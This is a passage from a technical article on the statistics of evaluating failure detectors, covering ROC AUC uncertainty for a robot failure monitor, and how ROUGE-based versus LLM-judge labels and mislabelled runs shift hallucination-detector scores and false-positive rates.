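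Hanley and McNeil's formula for the standard error of ROC AUC also assumes independent cases, so it needs the same care. If ten failures come from one difficult task, they provide little evidence of how a detector ranks failures on other tasks. Repeated attempts are less of a problem if the robot will only ever do the same six tasks in the same proportions, because new runs will then come from tasks the team has already sampled.

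### A robot monitor tested on 19 attempts

Tests on real robots can be far smaller than these requirements. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) break a robot model's activations into features with readable names, such as "gripper near the bowl", and train a monitor to recognise how those features behave during a failure. A real arm failed in 11 of 19 attempts to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, and the best monitor had a ROC AUC of 0.84 (95% interval 0.64 to 1.00). On a second task, stacking cups, 14 of 22 attempts failed, and the best monitor had a ROC AUC of 0.70 (0.49 to 0.90).

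The other measures are even less certain. On the stove task, the monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, so its recall could be from 39% to 94%. It raised one false alarm in eight successes, so its false-positive rate could be from 0.3% to 53%. Even with the threshold set at the highest score among those eight successes, the lowest false-positive rate that could be certified is 31%. ROC AUC at least shows that the monitor probably ranks failures above successes more often than chance would.

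Even that conclusion is somewhat optimistic, because 0.84 is the highest score among several monitors. Ahmed and colleagues specified them all in advance, but each estimate has a standard error of about 0.09, so the highest is likely to be partly luck. Their main monitor scored 0.70 and one that used the full activations scored 0.74, both with intervals that included 0.5.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that more training attempts would not improve the monitor. In simulation, monitors trained on equally few attempts still reached median ROC AUCs of 0.86 to 1.00, and on the real robot, ROC AUC didn't rise as the number of training attempts increased from 6 to 14. They attribute the modest scores on the real robot to its short recordings. An operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure, compared with 64 to 66% in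 simulation. This explanation is plausible, but redrawing the training attempts changed ROC AUC by about 0.1, which could hide a gradual improvement. More attempts would still narrow the intervals, even if they didn't improve the monitor.

### Labels from word overlap

All these calculations assume that the labels are correct. If errors are random, their effect on ROC AUC is easy to predict. Suppose half of all cases are failures and each label is wrong with probability $p$. In a pair with two correct labels, the detector is right with probability $A$. With two wrong labels, the probability is $1-A$, and with one wrong label, both cases really belong to the same group, so it is 1/2. Averaging over these possibilities gives the formula in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025):

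$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-2p)A + p.$$

If 10% of labels are wrong, a ROC AUC of 0.85 falls to 0.78 on average, and one of 0.80 falls to 0.74. The scores are lower and closer together, but the expected order of the detectors stays the same. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) derives the same average shift but warns that the shift can be much larger in the worst case, even for a good detector.

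Label errors that depend on the answer can change how detectors rank. Hallucination researchers often label answers using ROUGE, a score of word overlap with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* compared these labels with those from GPT-4o mini, a language model that judged whether each answer was correct. The table shows the ROC AUC of five detectors, averaged over three question sets. Eigenscore and effective rank measure how varied a model's activations are, and perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer.

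| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, overlap | Llama 3.1 8B, judge | Mistral 7B, overlap | Mistral 7B, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |

Semantic entropy ranked third on Llama and second on Mistral with the overlap labels, but first on both with the judge's labels. The largest drop in score after switching to the judge's labels was for perplexity on Mistral's answers to one question set, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop because it divides by the new value, but the drop is 31% of the old value. On Llama, several detectors scored higher with the judge's labels, so overlap labels don't always inflate scores.

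Answer length explains part of the change. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the overlap threshold, whether or not they were correct, and Eigenscore and effective rank tended to rise with length. These detectors therefore scored higher by flagging long answers that ROUGE had wrongly labelled as hallucinations. When the researchers lengthened Mistral's answers by repeating the same sentences, ROC AUC on one question set rose from 0.852 to as much as 0.964. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) also found that length affects both labels and detectors. After people checked 450 answers, the paper recommended language models as judges.

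The judge makes mistakes too. *The Illusion of Progress* had three people check each of 200 answers. Of the answers the judge labelled as hallucinations, 74% really were, compared with 40% for ROUGE. Both figures probably understate accuracy on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the 200 to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed.

Researchers can avoid some labelling by producing failures on purpose, for example by asking a language model to write wrong answers. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, found that such failures are much easier to detect than naturally occurring ones. A trained detector had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 99.6% on the deliberately written hallucinations in HaluEval, but only 66 to 69% on two datasets of natural hallucinations that people had labelled.

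### Mislabelled runs at low false-positive rates

When failures are rare, a few mislabelled runs can ruin a measurement at a low false-positive rate and leave ROC AUC almost unchanged. Suppose a share $q$ of the runs labelled as successes are really failures that nobody noticed. A good detector gives many of them high scores, so they look like false alarms. If the true false-positive rate is $F$ and recall is $R$, the measured false-positive rate is

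$$F_{\text{measured}} = (1-q)F + qR.$$

If $q$ is 1% and recall is 80%, a true rate of 0.1% is measured as about 0.9%, nine times the true value. At a threshold where the true rate is 20% and recall is 95%, the same $q$ gives a measured rate of 20.75%, and the error hardly matters.

Detector A catches 60% of failures at a false-positive rate of 1%. If 1% of the cases labelled as successes were actually failures, its measured recall at that rate would be only 38%, because the mislabelled failures would make up more than a third of the allowed false positives. Its ROC AUC would fall only from 0.795 to 0.792. Detector B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate would stay at about 3%, so the labelling errors mainly lower the measured recall of the detector that is good at low false-positive rates.

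Labeling errors also make it harder to set a threshold. A team with 59 calibration runs has to use the highest score as its threshold. If 1% of runs labeled as successes are really failures, there is a 45% chance that at least one is among the 59. A good detector may well give that run the highest score, which would make the threshold too high to catch most other failures.

ROC AUC is much less robust to successes mislabelled as failures. If a robot fails in 10 of 500 runs and someone also labels five successes as failures, a third of the labelled failures are false. A true ROC AUC of 0.85 would then appear as about 0.73, and measured recall would also fall. When failures are this rare, checking every run labelled as a failure takes little time and protects both measures from such errors.

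Checking the labelled successes takes longer, but those with the highest scores matter most at low false-positive rates. With 490 labelled successes and a 1% false-positive limit, reviewers could start with the top five or ten. Correcting labels only where one detector raised an alarm would give that detector an unfair advantage, so reviewers comparing detectors should check the highest-scoring successes from each.
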